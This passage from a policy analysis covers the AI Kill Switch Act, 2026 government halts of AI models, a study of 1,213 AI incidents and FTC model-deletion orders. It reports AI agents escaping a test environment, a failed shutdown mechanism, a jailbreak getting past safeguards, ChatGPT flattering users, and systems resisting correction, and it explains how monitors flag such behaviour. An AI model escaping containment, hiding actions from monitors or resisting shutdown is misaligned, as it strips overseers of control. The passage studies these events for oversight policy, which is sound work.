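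The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents would include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, would also count.

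That last definition is very broad. ChatGPT arguably pursued an unintended goal in April 2025 when it flattered its users. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a complete shutdown for flattery, but the Secretary would also decide what is proportionate.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm its compliance. DHS must then check that the company has complied, for example by inspecting the site. The EU AI Act lacks these duties to confirm a stop and preserve evidence. But the bill has no rule on when an order ends or what a company must show before it may restart.

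The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, but about 15% of one day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion. The second company might prefer to pay, and the government could then ask a court to intervene.

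### Whether the bill would have covered the events of 2026

The press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill deals with the problems behind both the Anthropic order and the July breach, but the bill's text makes this doubtful.

The evidence in June was that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The bill's list of incidents covers actions a system takes against the wishes of its developer or operator, and a user's jailbreak does not clearly belong on it. Fable 5 had also earned nothing in the previous calendar year, because Anthropic had not yet released it. If the $500 million test applies to each system separately, the law would not cover the newest models for months. According to the press release, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", but it might have had to do so even under this bill.

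Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others. DHS could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the agents escape. That argument would not bring the model that escaped in September under the bill, because OpenAI was using it only for research.

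Congress could close these gaps in coverage by including models used inside a company. At the end of November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

California's SB 1047 would have reached further in this respect. It required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping training, so it could have covered an unreleased research model. But it did not let an official order an emergency shutdown; the state would have had to go to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses cost as a starting point for selecting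 models.

Two other federal proposals would let the government act before an incident. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. Either would give officials better evidence than they had in June, but also far more control over companies that have done nothing wrong. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

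### The case for the bill, and the objections

Supporters of the bill argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The September failure is better evidence for their case than speculation about rogue AI, because OpenAI had a shutdown mechanism and it did not work. A legal duty would give companies a reason to maintain these mechanisms. The bill would help more if it also required tests, as EU law does for trading firms. Supporters also say that shutdown mechanisms let businesses move faster, since customers will trust a system that somebody can stop.

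Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who would use it, but the other two objections fully apply to the Act. "Shut down" could mean closing one company's service or ending every copy of a model on other companies' servers, and the broad definition of lost control gives very little guidance on when a shutdown would be justified.

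Naming the Secretary also creates a risk of misuse, because one official would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the remedy and hear the first appeal. Stan (2026) notes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the Trump administration would decide when to shut a model down. Any government could use the power to punish a company it disliked, or threaten to use it to extract concessions. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Some of this extended existing cooperation, and Anthropic may have been glad to offer the rest, but it negotiated while two of its main products were switched off.

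The government can already halt a model, with fewer safeguards than the bill would provide. The June order was unpublished and rested on a law written for another purpose. The bill would at least require a finding that a listed incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and it would allow a court challenge. These protections are a strong argument for a statute, but the bill does not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls instead. The safeguards would also be stronger if someone outside DHS had to confirm an order within a few days. Officials could still act at once in an emergency, but they could not keep a model offline for weeks on evidence that nobody outside DHS had seen.

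Shutting down a model also harms people who had no part in the incident. A hospital may use it to summarise records and a bank to detect fraud. Their contracts offer little protection. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a British guide for businesses, allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits without compensating customers for their losses. The guide adds that running the model in a British data centre would not prevent a suspension. Some businesses have started to ask AI suppliers for kill switches of their own, according to TechTarget, but a switch that lets a customer turn a model off does not help when the supplier withdraws it.

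In writing its rules, DHS would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure, and it could require companies to be able to move customers to an earlier version. Switching to an earlier version works when the fault is new, as in OpenAI's 2025 rollback. If the earlier version has the same fault, customers need a different supplier's model or staff who can do the work. Hospitals and banks should arrange this backup before an order arrives, because the bill provides no notice period.

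The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a harsher criticism, that the switch would cause a disaster. An attacker could, for example, gain control of it and turn off services across the country at once. The risk is real, but companies can already withdraw their models, as Anthropic did within hours. The bill would make such controls more reliable and perhaps more attractive to attackers, which is a reason to guard them well and require two people to approve a complete shutdown.

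### What evidence could justify a halt

In June the two sides disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and they had no common way to measure it. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would rate jailbreaks on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would score low on the first two. It might score high for ease, since it mostly involved asking the model to read and fix some code. Such a scale would make disputes clearer, but companies should not be the only ones to score their own models.

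When a model misbehaves without a user's help, the evidence often begins with an alert from a monitor. If real danger is rare, most alerts will be false even when the monitor is good. Suppose that one research run in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor catches 95% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so the share of alerts that are right is

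95/(95 + 999) ≈ 9%.

A 9% chance of danger is a good reason to hold a research run for half an hour while staff investigate, but a poor reason to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. A second, more careful check can raise the share of alerts that are correct. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones, about 86 true alerts and 20 false ones remain, so about 81% of the remaining alerts are correct. OpenAI's monitoring has similar stages, but the company did not publish their error rates in its account of the August pause.

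The detectors in OpenAI's first stage are a limited form of interpretability. A model computes long lists of numbers for every token, and a detector estimates whether those numbers resemble the ones that usually accompany, for example, an attempt to get into a forbidden system. This can give an early warning, but it does not explain why the model is making the attempt. An official defending a shutdown in court could say little more than how often the detector had been right before.

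Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same month that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

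A halt is easier to defend when it is based on something the model has visibly done. If a computer that should be offline connects to the internet, engineers can confirm it from the network's records without understanding the model, much as a trading firm can block an order that exceeds a limit. OpenAI now stops research jobs automatically on that evidence, but by then the model has already got out. Internal monitors might give a warning earlier, and even a fairly unreliable warning is enough to justify a short pause in research while someone checks.

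## Who stopped harmful AI systems in 1,213 recorded incidents

Most AI systems that cause harm are never halted in the way Anthropic and OpenAI carried out halts in 2026. Perez studied 1,213 recorded incidents and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them (80%). In the rest, the system was usually stopped by a decision from a company, agency or court, and seldom by a switch inside it. Perez concludes that stopping AI is more a legal problem than a technical one for most harms, but this conclusion depends heavily on how the study classifies deepfakes.

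The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue modelled on aviation accident registers and run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Since 2020, the database has collected reports of alleged harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, with a median date in 2024.

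### How two language models coded the incidents

Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model coded every incident from the database's summary and up to eight reports, without seeing the other's answers. The models first classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible.

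| Question | Both models gave the same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Was a stop feasible? | 60% | 0.32 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If most incidents involve no stop, two coders who answer "no stop" most of the time will often agree even if neither reads the reports. Where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

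κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and the kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. They therefore covered 17 of the 37 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when one answer dominates, as "no stop" does here. But on feasibility, chance would have produced only about 41% agreement, and the models still disagreed on two incidents in five.

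Perez personally decided many of the hard cases, including disputed ones about autonomous systems and physical harm. Perez used six fixed rules to settle other disagreements, and settled the rest by a general convention of choosing the answer that went against Perez's own thesis. For example, a stop counted even if only one model had found it. Perez registered this procedure publicly after looking at the disagreements in 200 incidents, but before applying it to the whole set.

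Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents that both had coded the same way, chosen mostly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five. The main result does not depend on the disputed cases. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and nobody changed, 82.6% involved no stop.

### Companies, agencies and courts

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
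|---|---|---|
| A private decision, usually by the developer or operator | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay counts as a private decision. The agency orders include the US Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after the plane's flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims. In one of the private claims, an Italian court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory and had to change.

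The 80% figure partly reflects a rule that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as not stopped. The same year, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, and the driver died. Harms like these are over before any manager or court can act. The 972 incidents without a stop therefore include both systems that people left running and accidents that lasted a second or two.

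The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Perez counts Uber's suspension of driverless testing in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, as a stop. The suspension seems no different from the mall's decision, since both came after the injury and prevented further ones.

The database also misses many stops that worked. There is no harm to report when a trading limit blocks a bad order or a company quietly withdraws a faulty model before it hurts anyone. The database accepts near harms, but somebody has to hear of one and report it. If companies had quietly stopped another 1,000 harmful systems, the true share of stops would be 56% instead of 20%. Nobody knows the real number, so the 80% applies only to publicly reported failures and is not the chance that a harmful system will keep running. Technical cut-offs are probably undercounted the most, because the best ones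 act before there is any harm.

### What was missing in the other 972

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a switch or a legal power and did not use it. In another 506, Perez judged that the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, engineers would have had to build the technology first.

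The balance reverses when the harm is physical:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Of the 51 technical gaps behind physical harms, 15 involved vehicles, nine involved robots, and 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Systems in the "technology missing" category usually had a way to stop. The Tesla had brakes and the security robot could stand still, but neither could recognise the danger in time.

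A similar reversal appears with autonomy. Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. A driverless car qualifies, but automatic emergency braking does not. Perez's published counts give the following breakdown:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
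|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 (18%) | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 (23%) | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 (32%) | 47 | 5 | 30 |

Perez emphasises that agentic systems mostly lacked technology, by 30 cases to five. But in 47 cases, more than both gaps combined, a stop was available and nobody used it. Unused stops also outnumbered both gaps among systems that assist a human decision. For both kinds of system, someone willing to act might have helped more than a new law or a better switch, as at the escalator near Boston where riders walked past a working button. The number of unused stops is uncertain because Perez's convention put many disputed cases in that category.

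Systems were stopped in 18% of incidents involving non-agentic systems and 32% of those involving agentic ones. With the type of harm held constant, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Another possible reason is that driverless cars often need permits, which regulators can suspend. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in 2021 and Cruise's in 2023. Perez reports the result with caution, partly because the models' classifications matched less often on autonomy than on what stopped a system.

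Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that Perez classed as resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Both are weak examples of a machine protecting itself from shutdown. The database version Perez used predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, so it provides little evidence about how often the newest agents resist.

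### Is stopping mostly a legal problem?

Perez's rules automatically count harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez reasons that a platform can delete a fake video once it knows about it, but that there is no duty to do so and no remedy that works across borders. Perez also acknowledges that no platform can reliably screen such content before anyone sees it, so someone who wants to prevent first publication could just as reasonably call the gap technical.

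Perez tested part of this rule's effect. It settled 78 disagreements between the models in favour of a legal gap. Moving those 78 to the group of unused stops lowers the legal share from 80% to 77%, and counting them as technical lowers it to 68%. This is too mild a test, because the models also applied the rule to cases on which they agreed. Both models mention it in their reasons for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. Leaving those out gives 257 legal gaps against 126 technical ones, or 67%. Counting them as technical gives

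257/632 ≈ 41%,

and the conclusion reverses. The figure of 249 comes from a word search of the models' explanations, and some of these cases might have counted as legal gaps without the rule. Still, a single classification decision is enough to determine whether the problem looks mainly legal or mainly technical.

A duty to remove deepfakes also would not stop the AI systems that made them. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already imposes such a duty for intimate images published without consent. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and try to find identical copies. Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026, according to a warning letter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Most of the incidents Perez studied therefore happened before the duty applied.

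The boundary between a missing power and an unused one is also unclear. If a company could switch off its own harmful system but no law requires it to, one coder may say that a stop was available, and another that nobody had the authority to compel it. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents. Perez's main example of a legal gap, the COMPAS risk score, looks more like an unused power than a missing one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and had the power to stop its use at sentencing in the state, but allowed it with some cautions.

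Two of the study's findings do not depend on these choices and are still useful. Most recorded stops came from people with the authority to order them, and physical harms happened mainly because a system could not detect danger in time. Both findings fit Michigan's sepsis alerts and Cruise's robotaxi. They do not support ranking law above engineering in general, because the overall percentage depends on the mix of incidents in the database, and deepfakes are more likely to be recorded there than less noticeable failures.

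The study also cannot show whether learning systems are harder to stop than others, because Perez did not record whether a system had learned its rule from data or was still learning. Some of the systems, such as the 737 MAX's flight-control software, followed handwritten rules. Future researchers could record whether a model changed between the first report of harm and the stop, which would help show whether adaptive models leave people less time to act.

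### Orders to delete a model

Agencies can do more than suspend a system. In a few cases, the FTC has ordered companies to destroy models they built with people's data. One was Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. JOLT Digest notes that it also used customers' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep the product it had made from them.

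The order became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the user had agreed to their creation. The 90-day deadline also applied to any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, even one trained mostly on other people's photos. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* describes an earlier order of this kind, from 2019, which required the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.

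Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and send the FTC a compliance report after a year. The FTC could also demand more records and interview staff who agreed to talk, and it published the compliance report after a privacy group asked for it. The company, by then renamed Paravision, addressed the deletion requirement in one sentence, saying that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. It added that the technology it sold was not trained on data from Ever. The threat of a perjury charge is a deterrent, but the company did not say in the report how many models it deleted or how it searched for copies.

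An inspector can check that a file is gone from one server but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy on another. Perez adds that further training can make a derived model difficult to recognise. Suppose a company trains model B from model A, then deletes A and keeps training B on new photos. The order covers B, but B's weights and answers may no longer look much like A's. Inspectors would have a better chance of identifying B if companies had to record which data and which earlier model went into each version. Deletion can also destroy evidence of what a model did. The Everalbum order allows for this by letting the company keep material it is legally required to preserve, for example for a lawsuit.

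The FTC used the remedy again against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020 the chain scanned shoppers' faces to find suspected thieves, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC's complaint (2023) describes how staff might follow shoppers or ban them from the store when the system reported a match. In February 2024, a judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). It barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and gave it 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Rite Aid also had to tell companies that had received this material to delete it, and ask them to confirm the deletion in writing.

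By then Rite Aid had not scanned shoppers' faces for more than three years, so the order kept it from resuming but did not stop a system in use. After the ban, the chain must test any such system before using it and at least once a year afterwards. It must stop using the system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm customers and does not fix the problem promptly. Unlike most of the laws in Perez's survey of forty instruments, the order states both when to stop and what the company must show before it can start again.

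The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In December 2025 it set aside an order against the AI writing company Rytr, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). That order had banned a service and did not require Rytr to delete a model, but setting it aside shows a more lenient approach to AI companies. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

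Companies still sometimes delete models after an FTC case. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026, after the agency settled with OkCupid, that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models, and it is unknown whether other models derived from them are still in use.
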